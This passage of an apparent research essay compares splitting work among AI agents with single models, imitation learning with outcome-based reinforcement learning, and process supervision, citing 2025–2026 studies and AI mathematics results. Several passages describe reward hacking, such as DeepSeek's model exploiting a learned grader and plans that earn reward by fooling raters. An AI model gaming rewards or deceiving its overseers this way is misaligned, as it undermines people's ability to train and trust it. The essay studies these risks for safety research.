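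Ought had taken small steps in that direction. In one prototype, a person worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by answering questions. The software could then use the recorded answers to evaluate every later expression without help. But this task also has explicit rules. Ought trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to split less regular questions. That system correctly answered about 30% of a set of multi-part factual questions, and its way of splitting numerical estimation questions matched the human way only 15% of the time.

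The defence is convincing for the relay and the reading tests, where short turns and lack of practice explain much of the failure. It is less convincing for the film reviews and the novels, where the worker lacked a fact from elsewhere in the text. A larger tree helps only if someone in it knows to ask for that fact. The defence also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because supporters can blame any failure on a tree that was too small.

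A fairer test would keep the questions fixed and check whether accuracy rises as the tree grows. Of the early experiments, only the one on film reviews did this, and it compared just two depths of argument. GPT-3's falling scores do not show whether larger trees help, because each extra level of nesting made the arithmetic harder. The book summaries came closest to a large automated tree, since a model did all the summarising. But a fixed program decided where to divide the text, and no part of the tree could send a question to another.

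## Do teams of AI agents pay a price for splitting work today?

Researchers can now test the effect of splitting work on much stronger models than GPT-3. A current language model can work on a long task as an agent, which means it takes an action, such as running a search, and uses the result to choose the next one. To test whether splitting the work hurts performance, researchers give the same task to one agent and to a team of agents that use the same model.

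The difference between a lone agent and a team is evidence only about what is lost by splitting up work. Developers train today's agents partly by reinforcement learning, so neither the lone agent nor the team is limited to what people would do. These teams also differ from iterated amplification in that they skip distillation, so they have to coordinate again for every answer, and their members often read whole documents instead of about ten words.

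### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers compared a lone agent with four designs:

- Independent agents each work on the task, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
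- A centralised team has a coordinator that divides up the task, checks what the workers send back and combines it. The workers do not talk to one another. This design is the closest to H working with copies of X.
- A decentralised team has no leader, and its members discuss the task in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also exchange messages.

All the systems had the same tools and prompts. The researchers also capped the total number of iterations, so each member of a team got fewer than an agent working alone. Their account of token use is inconsistent. They give an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every design, but also describe the teams as using 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the lone agent. If the teams did use more tokens, they had an advantage, and the scores understate how much splitting the work hurts performance.

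The table shows average success rates, rounded to whole percentages.

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

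Decentralised teams did slightly better than the lone agent at web searches (35%) and office tasks (66%). Across all the tasks and team designs, using a team lowered the success rate by an average of 0.3%. The small differences on command-line tasks and software bugs mean little, because each combination covered only 20 problems.

In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. None needed the others' results to start. A single agent had to do these tasks in sequence and covered each less thoroughly.

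Minecraft crafting is different because each action changes which actions are possible next. To make a diorite wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave only one of its three workers a necessary job. It assigned one of the others to research the recipe, which could be looked up instantly, and the other to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

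Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call a coordination tax. A lone agent has everything it has read and done in a single record, whereas a team has to compress this into messages, which lose detail and use up effort that could have gone into the task. Centralised teams took 28 turns on average, compared with 7 for the lone agent. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents, and the researchers' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. Turns need not grow this fast in a tree like HCH. Its members exchange messages only with the person directly above them and the people directly below, so the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of members.

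Splitting also prevented some errors. Agents working alone had the whole record but still overlooked something they had already established at a rate of 16–25%. Adding a coordinator reduced this to 8%.

The researchers also found that teams tended to help only where a lone agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time, since better scores leave less to gain. If this holds, better models will make teams less useful for any given task. But the threshold is only a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it weakened once the researchers accounted for having just six sets of tasks. How the work divides seems to matter more than how hard it is. A lone agent did about equally well at financial analysis and command-line tasks, yet a team with a coordinator scored 28 points higher than the lone agent on the first and 7 points lower on the second.

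### One agent playing every part

Some teams of agents may be unnecessary. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) turned each role in teams of three or four agents into a skill, a set of written instructions that a single agent can select and follow. In the team for school mathematics, for example, one agent broke the problem into steps, another did the calculations and a third checked them. Li had one call to GPT-4o-mini do all three jobs in order.

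| Task | Accuracy, team | Accuracy, one agent | Tokens, team | Tokens, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| Writing Python code | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long. The perfect scores for Python are uninformative because Li checked only that the code had valid syntax. The single agent followed the same steps as the teams, so the other two rows suggest that the teams used more tokens and time because they gave those steps to separate workers, who each had to receive the context again.

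Li argues that this merger works only if the agents can take turns, share one history and use the same model. It fails for teams whose members debate, make independent attempts or hold private information. It would also fail for iterated amplification if the method's safety depends on no agent seeing the whole input. A developer could save tokens by merging the copies of X into one agent, but a manipulative message would then reach all of them at once.

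A single agent also has trouble when it has too many skills to choose from. Li tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that the model chose reliably up to a critical size, after which its accuracy dropped sharply, especially when many skills were similar. Grouping the skills and having the model choose a group first helped.

### Half the tokens, on different questions

Another set of figures appears to show that teams use fewer tokens than single agents. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, analysed 2,196 runs from a competition in which AI agents answered questions about industrial equipment. Single-agent runs used 121,000 tokens on average, nearly twice the 63,000 used by multi-agent runs.

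However, the two groups answered different questions. The single-agent questions included some about work orders, which are records of maintenance jobs. One of these, about how to bundle three years of repairs to a cooling unit, took 373,000 tokens on average. The multi-agent questions were simpler to research, such as which of the unit's faults its temperature sensors could detect. Patel and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in questions. Without the work-order questions, the single-agent average falls to about 61,000 tokens, almost the same as the teams' average.

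Even that comparison is not controlled, because the remaining questions also differ. To measure the effect of splitting the work, the organisers would have had to run the same questions with one agent and with several. Token counts also don't measure delays. The multi-agent runs took the longest, averaging 203 seconds, compared with 145 for the token-heavy work-order questions.

### Votes can rescue a long chain

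Errors compound along a chain of steps, as they do in a tree. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

A team can have three agents attempt each step and take the majority answer. If each agent is right with probability p and the agents err independently, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.99 this is 0.9997, and all 100 steps now succeed about 97% of the time. The team makes three times as many attempts, but is much more likely to succeed. Splitting the task makes voting possible, because two agents can easily agree on one small step, whereas two attempts at the whole task will rarely match in every detail.

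The calculation depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that 99 of the steps are easy, with an error rate of about 0.1%, and that the model gets the remaining step wrong 90% of the time. Average reliability is still 99%. One agent completes the task in 9% of attempts, but a majority vote among three succeeds in only 3%, because the voters usually agree on the wrong answer to the hard step. Adding more voters would lower that rate further.

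Copies of one model are likely to share errors like this because they had the same training. Copies of a model that imitates one person would have the same problem, since they would share that person's misconceptions.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined voting with splitting work into extremely small pieces. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Reasoning models working alone had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed with slightly more.

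Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The call receives the previous move, the current position of the disks and the strategy to follow. It returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats each step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

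1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

A small increase in k can greatly improve the odds of success. With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes at every step gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1-mini made few enough errors that a lead of three was enough, and MAKER solved the puzzle perfectly.

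By the same mathematics, small pieces cost less. If each call had to make many moves, two calls would rarely produce the same correct sequence, so the system would need far more attempts. At 99% reliability per move, splitting the task into pieces of 100 moves would cost roughly 2.7 times as much as splitting it into single moves, and pieces of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much.

By Christiano's standard, an overhead of three or four times that slowly rises with the length of the task would be a bad sign. But he is comparing against a rival that can do the task, and the undivided models could not do this one move by move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a rival free to write a computer program could solve the puzzle with almost no computation. They chose it to test reliability, not as a useful application.

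Separate calls rarely failed on the same step. When the researchers ran 10,000 random steps twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, one step needed 18 votes because several calls misread which disk was on top of a peg. MAKER also discards badly formatted answers and unusually long ones, because both are often signs of faulty reasoning. About 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

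The bigger limitation is that the prompt contained the strategy. The calls only had to carry out a given split, and all they needed to know about earlier steps was a short description of three pegs. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish such execution from insight, which includes working out how to divide a problem. In a small experiment where agents also proposed and voted on the splits, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was given and 95% of the six-digit pairs. This is encouraging, but there are well-known ways to split multiplication.

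### When the model chooses the split

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split the work. Their system stores a long text in a programming environment instead of feeding it directly into the model. The model writes code to inspect the text, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces. In the deeper versions, those calls can split their own pieces and make further calls, like the members of Ought's imagined tree.

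One version could write code but could not make further calls, which helps separate the benefit of splitting work between calls from the benefit of handling the text with code. The table gives scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls.

| Task | Model alone | Code, no further calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in 1,000 documents | 0% | 88% | 91% | 92% |
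| Questions about a large body of code | 24% | 58% | 62% | 58% |
| Labelling and counting nearly every line | 44% | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| Comparing nearly every pair of lines | 0.1% | 44% | 58% | 76% |

The 1,000 documents did not fit into GPT-5's input, so the model alone scored zero. Code accounts for almost all of the improvement on that task because a program can search for the few relevant passages. Splitting matters much more in the last two rows, where the answer depends on the meaning of nearly every line. Separate model calls can label lines by their meaning, which a keyword search cannot do.

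The extra cost was moderate. Comparing pairs of lines cost an average of $0.16 per question with the model alone and $0.39 with three levels of calls. For counting lines, the average rose from $0.14 to $0.51. With one level of calls, the median run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer raised the average.

Deeper splitting did not help every model. The line-counting score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48% with one level of calls to 32% with three. This model often made programming errors, and at greater depth its sub-calls could make them too.

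Zhang and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on problems with many interdependent steps, where they could compare splits the model found on its own with splits it made after receiving hints.

| Subject | Model alone | Its own split | Split with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Chess | 37% | 93% | 99% |
| Chemistry | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Mathematics | 26% | 6% | 32% |
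| Computer science | 40% | 11% | 46% |

Some of the gains in logic and chess probably come from being able to write code. In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse than it had alone when it had to work out how to divide the problem, but somewhat better than alone when it received advice on how to do so. The problems could therefore be split, but the model failed to find a good split on its own.

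Training can make a model better at splitting tasks. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 successful examples of a larger model doing this. Its scores on tasks unrelated to the training rose by a median of 28%, and it made fewer mistakes and ran more than three times as fast. H′ would learn to split questions in a similar way, but from a person's examples.

### More levels, worse answers

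In March 2026, Wang (2026) reproduced this work in *Think, But Don't Overthink* with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and got less favourable results. Both models found a phrase hidden in a long text every time when they worked alone. DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 85% with one level of calls and 70% with two. The average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 345.

In one failure, DeepSeek was asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text and gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics. It had lost track of the text and relied on general knowledge.

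On the line-counting task, Kimi scored 87% alone, 60% with one level of calls and 55% with two. DeepSeek scored 0% alone and 42% with one level, but the 0% is misleading because the model had found the answers and written them in the wrong format. Formatting mistakes also explain some of the failures with extra calls, so not all of the loss came from splitting. The test had only 20 questions per condition, each run once. It also used texts of at most 65,536 tokens, half the length used in the original experiment. Kimi could handle these without help, so it had little to gain from splitting them.

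### Which tasks divide well

Splitting work does little harm when a short message can tell the next agent everything it needs and somebody already knows the right steps. The Towers of Hanoi is the extreme case. Voting can then make a chain of unreliable steps reliable, and cheap models may be good enough to do the work.

Splitting work among agents is useful, and often worth several times the price of using a single model, when the agents can investigate separate matters or when the material is too large for one model to use well. Financial analysis and comparing thousands of pairs of lines are examples. Kimi's results suggest that the advantage shrinks as single models get better at handling long inputs.

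Splitting work severely hurts performance when each step depends on a situation that keeps changing, as in Minecraft, or when the model has to decide how to divide the task and does it poorly. Adding more voters doesn't help in either case, because they all lack the same information or work on the same wrong subproblem.

A large task may contain work of all these kinds. In the transit example, separate workers could estimate the costs of the two designs with little loss, but the work of drawing up a timetable would be harder to divide because moving one train affects the next.

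## Can a system that only imitates people keep up with one trained on results?

Comparing lone agents with teams measures only the performance lost by splitting up work. A system limited to what people would do may also perform worse because of that limit, even on a task that it does in one piece.

### How a model can pass its teachers

If one mathematician in 100 would try a certain trick on a certain kind of problem, a perfect imitator tries it in 1% of its attempts.

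Training on results raises that share. Suppose attempts that use the trick succeed 90% of the time and all other attempts succeed 30% of the time. In a simple form of outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts and the developer trains it only on the successes. An attempt with the trick is three times as likely to be kept, so each round triples the odds that the model uses it. The share rises from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21% and 45% in four rounds, and passes 98% in eight. Reward-seeking can spread through a model in the same way, although the trick in this example is useful.

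Once the trick is common, the model often combines it with something else, and some of those combinations will be new to people. After many rounds, the model may behave very differently from anything in its human data. But training can only reward tricks that the model stumbles on, so developers start with a model that has already learned from human writing. AlphaZero didn't need human examples because it could play against itself.

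An imitator can make up some of the difference by trying many times when a computer can check the answers. If it finds a valid proof in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts will include at least one valid proof about 63% of the time. The developer has to pay for those attempts on every new problem, but pays for training on results only once. If the imitator's chance per attempt is one in a million, it needs a million attempts for the same 63% chance, so for practical purposes it can't solve the problem.

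### What reasoning models gained

Until 2024, language models learned mostly by predicting human writing, usually with some later training on human ratings. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, its first reasoning model, to write out long working before answering. In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, examined where the gains from this training came from. He relied mainly on scores on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students.

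OpenAI's chart of o1's reinforcement learning shows that using 100 times as much computation for this training raised the model's contest score from about 33% to 66%. A later chart, based on another version of the contest, continues through o3, the next model. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training computation increases 10,000-fold.

Ord also compared a base model with the reasoning model made from it. The reasoning model did notably better when both wrote out the same amount of reasoning, but much more of its improvement came from being able to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

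The second effect partly favors imitation, because iterated amplification also gives a system more time to think. If Ord is right, amplification was meant to supply much of what reinforcement learning added. However, the base model could not use the extra length well until it was trained with reinforcement learning. People rarely write down thousands of lines of false starts and corrections, so an imitator has few examples of reasoning at that length to learn from.

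### Why more of this training gets expensive

Ord's main conclusion was that reinforcement learning scales badly. A model learning to predict text gets a correction at every word, while a model trained by reinforcement learning can write thousands of words on a hard problem and get only a single mark, right or wrong. He estimated that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as text prediction does.

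He compared two ways to get the same improvement. Each figure in the table is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation.

| Improvement | By more reinforcement learning | By longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The step from o1 to o3 | 10 | 3 |
| From 20% to 80% on the AIME | 10,000 | 100 |
| A step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is the least certain because it combines his ratio with other researchers' estimates of how run-time computation trades off against training computation.

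The early gains were cheap only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If the initial training on text costs 100 and reinforcement learning costs 1, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that the two costs were already equal for Grok 4. Ord expected one more jump at most before the cheap gains ran out. After that, progress would depend more on longer reasoning, which a developer pays for on every question.

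This would help an imitator, because its rivals could no longer extend their lead so easily. But Ord's ratios come from a few company charts, some with the numbers removed from the axes, and they hold only if training methods stay about as efficient as they were. AI systems' mathematical results in 2026 show no sign of a slowdown in that field. These results don't refute Ord either, since longer reasoning, better training methods or a larger base model could all have contributed to them.

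### Joe today and Joe next month

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in March 2026. He argued that a model cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning, however much human data it has. He means learning that permanently changes the learner, as when AlphaZero improves over a million games or a 15-year-old becomes a world expert by 35. No system of notes could replace those 20 years of learning.

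When a person studies for months, the connections between their neurons change. The equivalent in a language model would be a change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but developers normally freeze these when training ends. After that, only the model's activations can change. These are the temporary values it computes as it reads and writes. To imitate the person, the model would have to reproduce with temporary values what the person achieves by changing their brain.

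Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and can also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, because the training data contain plenty of writing by people who know some. He doubts that it can imitate Joe's learning during that month in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has studied yet.

Byrnes sharpens the argument by replacing Joe with a machine. A small network learns the video game Breakout by trial and error over a million steps, while a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, learns to predict the small network's moves. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the small network's learning rule and run it. A real transformer learns whichever fixed computation comes closest to predicting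 the moves. The only practical way to find the result of millions of updates is to carry them out, and Byrnes says that a system doing this is running the learning algorithm itself and is no longer an imitator.

A developer could test this in chess by training AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and then training a transformer on the complete record of its improvement. Byrnes is confident that the transformer, with its weights frozen, could not continue the trend to 3500, far above any human player. Another participant in the debate described how a language model might improve at Go in a similar way. It would write out a position, the 14 best moves and the 14 best replies to each, about 200 positions, and use them to improve its estimate of who is winning. Then it would train on the improved estimate. Byrnes did not object to this, because the training step changes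 the weights.

A commenter offered as a counterexample an experiment in which a model trained to imitate another agent's learning history then improved faster than that agent had. Byrnes replied that the model had probably seen the agent's later and better play. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, and then wins in two, has learned how to beat that opponent but may not have learned anything about how to learn. The commenter conceded the point about the main result. A fair test would train the model only on history from when the agent was still mediocre and see whether the model overtakes it.

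### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes often uses a thought experiment in which a developer removes linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it from a model's training data. The developer then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's input and asks hard questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, but nobody has run the experiment.

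His reason is that the concepts build on one another. A reader cannot understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices, and a typical sentence in the middle of the book connects one unfamiliar idea to another. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each building on the one below, and then produces one token. If understanding the sentence takes more steps than there are layers, the model has to output a token before completing those steps. For the next token, it starts again at the bottom layer with the same weights. A student would also be lost at first, but after a few weeks her brain would have changed enough for the sentence to make sense.

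Yudkowsky's one-day workers had a similar difficulty with algebra, partly because each had so little time. Byrnes's model has access to every book and can write with no limit on length, so the thought experiment isolates a limit that would remain even if nobody split the task.

The main reply is that the model can write notes for itself. A model with 100 layers can perform at most 100 sequential steps in one pass, but up to a million while writing 10,000 tokens, because each token carries information from the last layer back to the first. The model could work out what a matrix is, then write an explanation in a form it can process quickly whenever it needs the idea again. The stored activations for that explanation would do much the same job as changed weights. The commenter who defended this view agreed that current models are bad at writing such notes, and doubted that training them to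 predict text would teach them how. Reinforcement learning might, by rewarding notes that prove useful later.

Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook material. Textbooks already contain good explanations, and he believes that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model with no prior exposure to matrices. If the student sent her notes back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject.

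With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token in the notes carries at most 17 bits from the top of the model to the bottom, whereas a layer works with thousands of numbers. But the model can read thousands of earlier tokens at once, so an explanation can be as long as it needs to be. Whether any explanation would be good enough depends on the model, and the filtered-library experiment could settle this for a particular one. The commenter also thought that AI systems might automate AI research without learning anything so deeply, because they already know the statistics and computer science that most of that research needs.

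Another critic pointed out that the obstacle is the transformer, not imitation. A frozen transformer has the same number of layers whether it learned from human text or from rewards. Byrnes accepts that his argument covers both, so it gives a frozen model trained on results no advantage over a frozen imitator, and imitation becomes a disadvantage only when developers let the weights keep changing. Every change then needs some signal about what to learn. A system trained on results can get that signal from successes and failures in a field that nobody has explored, but an imitator needs a person to have explored it first.

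Neither kind of system can rely on continual learning yet. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether models could absorb recent news, changes to open-source software and a user's changing preferences. Methods that look up stored information and methods that update the model's weights both failed systematically at tasks such as revising an outdated belief or combining a new fact with older knowledge. These tasks are much easier than learning a new branch of mathematics from nothing.

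### A plan that depends on better imitation

Cole Wyeth thinks imitators will learn to learn. In 2025, he and Abram Demski developed a proposal called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, which resembles iterated amplification but treats the helper as a possible enemy. It begins with a trusted person, the principal. Developers build an advisor slightly more intelligent than the principal, and the two work together under rules designed so that following the advice cannot be expected to harm the principal. An imitator then learns from the record of their work and becomes the next principal, with a slightly more intelligent advisor of its own, and the cycle repeats.

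A small gamble illustrates the kind of rule they want. The principal can take $6 or draw one of ten tickets, each worth either $10 or nothing. Working out which tickets are winners takes a calculation that is too hard for the principal. If the advisor proves that seven tickets are winners, the principal should draw, because the gamble is worth $7 on average even if the other three are worthless. If the advisor proves this for only five, the principal should take the $6, because the other five may be losers that the advisor chose not to disclose.

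The answer changes if the other five tickets are too hard for the advisor as well. Then the advisor can't have hidden anything about them, so the principal can treat each as having an even chance of winning. The gamble is worth $7.50, with $5 from the proven tickets and $2.50 from the rest, so the principal should draw. The principal would turn down useful advice if it always assumed the worst, but would be easy to cheat if it never did.

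Wyeth accepts that the plan has an alignment tax and that imitation is not yet faithful enough to implement it. But the AI he fears is one that copes well with situations unlike its training data, and he sees no reason why imitation learning should gain that ability much later than other methods. If imitation proves untrustworthy, developers could implement most of the plan with human principals, at a higher alignment tax.

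Byrnes replied that the first round of imitation would be "a giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities", because the copy could not go on learning for years as the person can. He also does not think that imitation will necessarily keep pace with other methods. If nobody had ever played Go, imitation would be a hopeless way to build a Go program, but AlphaZero would work just as well.

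Developers could add another form of learning to the copy, but Byrnes thinks this would remove the reason for trusting it. In his example, a program learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by trying to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

Wyeth instead meant a system trained only to imitate people, but over much longer periods, so that it picks up how they learn as well as what they know. It might even update its own weights, using a rule acquired through imitation. Byrnes conceded that if developers could write down a family of learning algorithms that included the teacher's, imitation could in principle identify the right one. Developers would still have to invent that family, and it is hard to see where they would find enough recordings of people learning for years at a time.

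The two did not reach agreement. Wyeth had prominently argued that models need to change their weights to learn properly, but he said that relying on this view had made his predictions worse. He now leans slightly towards betting that modest additions, such as occasional further training on a model's own reasoning, will be enough. He also now doubts that his plan would work as it stands, for a reason unrelated to imitation. The rule about tickets requires the principal to know what the advisor could not have calculated, and a language model may have done an enormous amount of relevant calculation during training.

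### The mathematics of 2026

To support his case, Byrnes said that mathematicians thought language models had not come up with useful new concepts. Results from later that year are directly relevant to this claim.

In May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative for bringing in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, though people substantially improved on it within weeks. But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told reporters that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and had simply worked like an amazing mathematician, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

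OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, in September, a system built on another internal model proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Its agents took about 88 hours to settle a question that had been open for about 90 years. How much they relied on people's work is disputed. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with a colleague at Anthropic, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on his drafts.

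Then, on October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that nearly all came from a single agent and a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the cost of that computation very roughly at $100 to $1,000. They also give the success rate as 372 out of about 4,000 problems attempted. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14.

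The Unique Games Conjecture is one of the results with a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains it roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Proofs in this area often use a code, a way of writing down a solution so that a few random checks will expose a false one. Moshkovitz wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and compared it to the work of aliens.

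Other results in the release also departed from the approaches people had been using. Mathematicians had long known that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They had failed to extend this to fractions because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions, and the model's proof does not need one. Aaronson notes that a new method of multiplying matrices takes a completely different approach from the earlier record-holders. However, Leech and colleagues rate a major result on the distribution of prime numbers as unprecedented in significance but low in originality, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

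These results undercut the evidence that Byrnes cited in March, because at least one specialist now credits a model with a new construction at the centre of a famous proof. They test his main argument less well, because the model spent hours rather than years on a typical problem and already had the relevant mathematics in its weights. A code invented for one proof is also a single new concept, whereas linear algebra has dozens that depend on one another. But a few of the results build on others. The proof about fractions, for example, relies on two other new theorems from the same release, so the system can take at least a few steps beyond what people knew.

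We can learn even less from the results about pure imitation. OpenAI's announcement did not explain how it had trained the model, so outsiders can't tell how much it learned from human text and how much from rewards. No one has published what a plain imitator would achieve on the same 4,000 problems with the same amount of computing and a proof checker. If the new code is as strange as Moshkovitz found it, a system that imitates people would be unlikely to propose it. But part of the strangeness may come from the writing, which she called horrible. She also suspects that another proof exists, based on a more natural code that people already know, and an imitator would have a better chance of finding that one. People were making progress too, and three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

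Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training on results, because a computer can check a proof in Lean within hours. Nobody can check a transit plan that way, so a developer could not run many rounds of training on transit plans. An imitator's disadvantage is therefore probably largest in fields where results are easy to check, but those are also the fields where it can best compensate by making many attempts and keeping the ones that pass.

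## What does it cost to judge the steps or keep them readable?

Developers can also compromise between imitating people and training only on results. One way is process supervision, in which a grader judges each step of the work as well as the result. The model can take steps a person wouldn't, as long as the grader approves them. Another way is to train on results while keeping the model's written reasoning informative enough for a reader to check. Both restrict a model less than imitation does, so they might reduce its capability less.

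### Two reasons to reward a step

Suppose a model that plans transit networks proposes a depot on the edge of the city. A developer could have the model finish the plan many times with the depot and many times without it, then reward the proposal if the plans with the depot score higher. Alternatively, a human planner could read the proposal and reward it only if they see why it would help.

Grading steps by their results can speed up training, because the model learns which steps deserve credit, but it does nothing for safety. If a plan scores well by fooling the people who rate it, every step that helped fool them also earns a reward. An overseer who approves only steps that make sense would not reward such a step unless it fooled the overseer too. The safety argument for process supervision therefore depends on an overseer who understands the steps and approves of them.

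Most of the evidence about performance comes from mathematics, where these two reasons are hard to separate because a valid line of a proof both makes sense to a reader and helps to reach the right answer.

### From school mathematics to DeepSeek-R1

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues trained models on mathematical word problems, either by rewarding only the answers or by judging the steps, which is called process supervision. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), rewarding only the answers needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while process supervision made errors in the reasoning much rarer. Lightman and colleagues studied process supervision further in 2023. At that stage its main drawback seemed to be the labels it needed.

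The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite approach with R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions at that stage. DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, so it rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting but left the reasoning unconstrained. R1-Zero's average score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

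DeepSeek also chose not to train a second network to grade R1-Zero's answers or steps. It had found that such graders are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation. The company saw reward hacking with a learned grader for helpfulness, when rewards kept rising while the model's performance in programming contests fell.

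*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the development of R1, lists two further difficulties that led DeepSeek to drop an early attempt at process supervision. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

The objection about reward hacking applies to any learned grader, including one that grades only answers. DeepSeek could avoid learned graders because simple rules can check a mathematical answer and test cases can check a program. A developer who wants good transit plans has no such check, and would need a fallible grader for the plans as well as for the steps.

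DeepSeek gave up a little performance to make R1's reasoning more readable. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within the same reasoning, so for R1 the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. When it tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the language stayed consistent, mathematical performance was about the same, and coding performance was slightly worse. The loss was small, but writing in one language is not much to require of a model.

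### Better answers, worse reasoning

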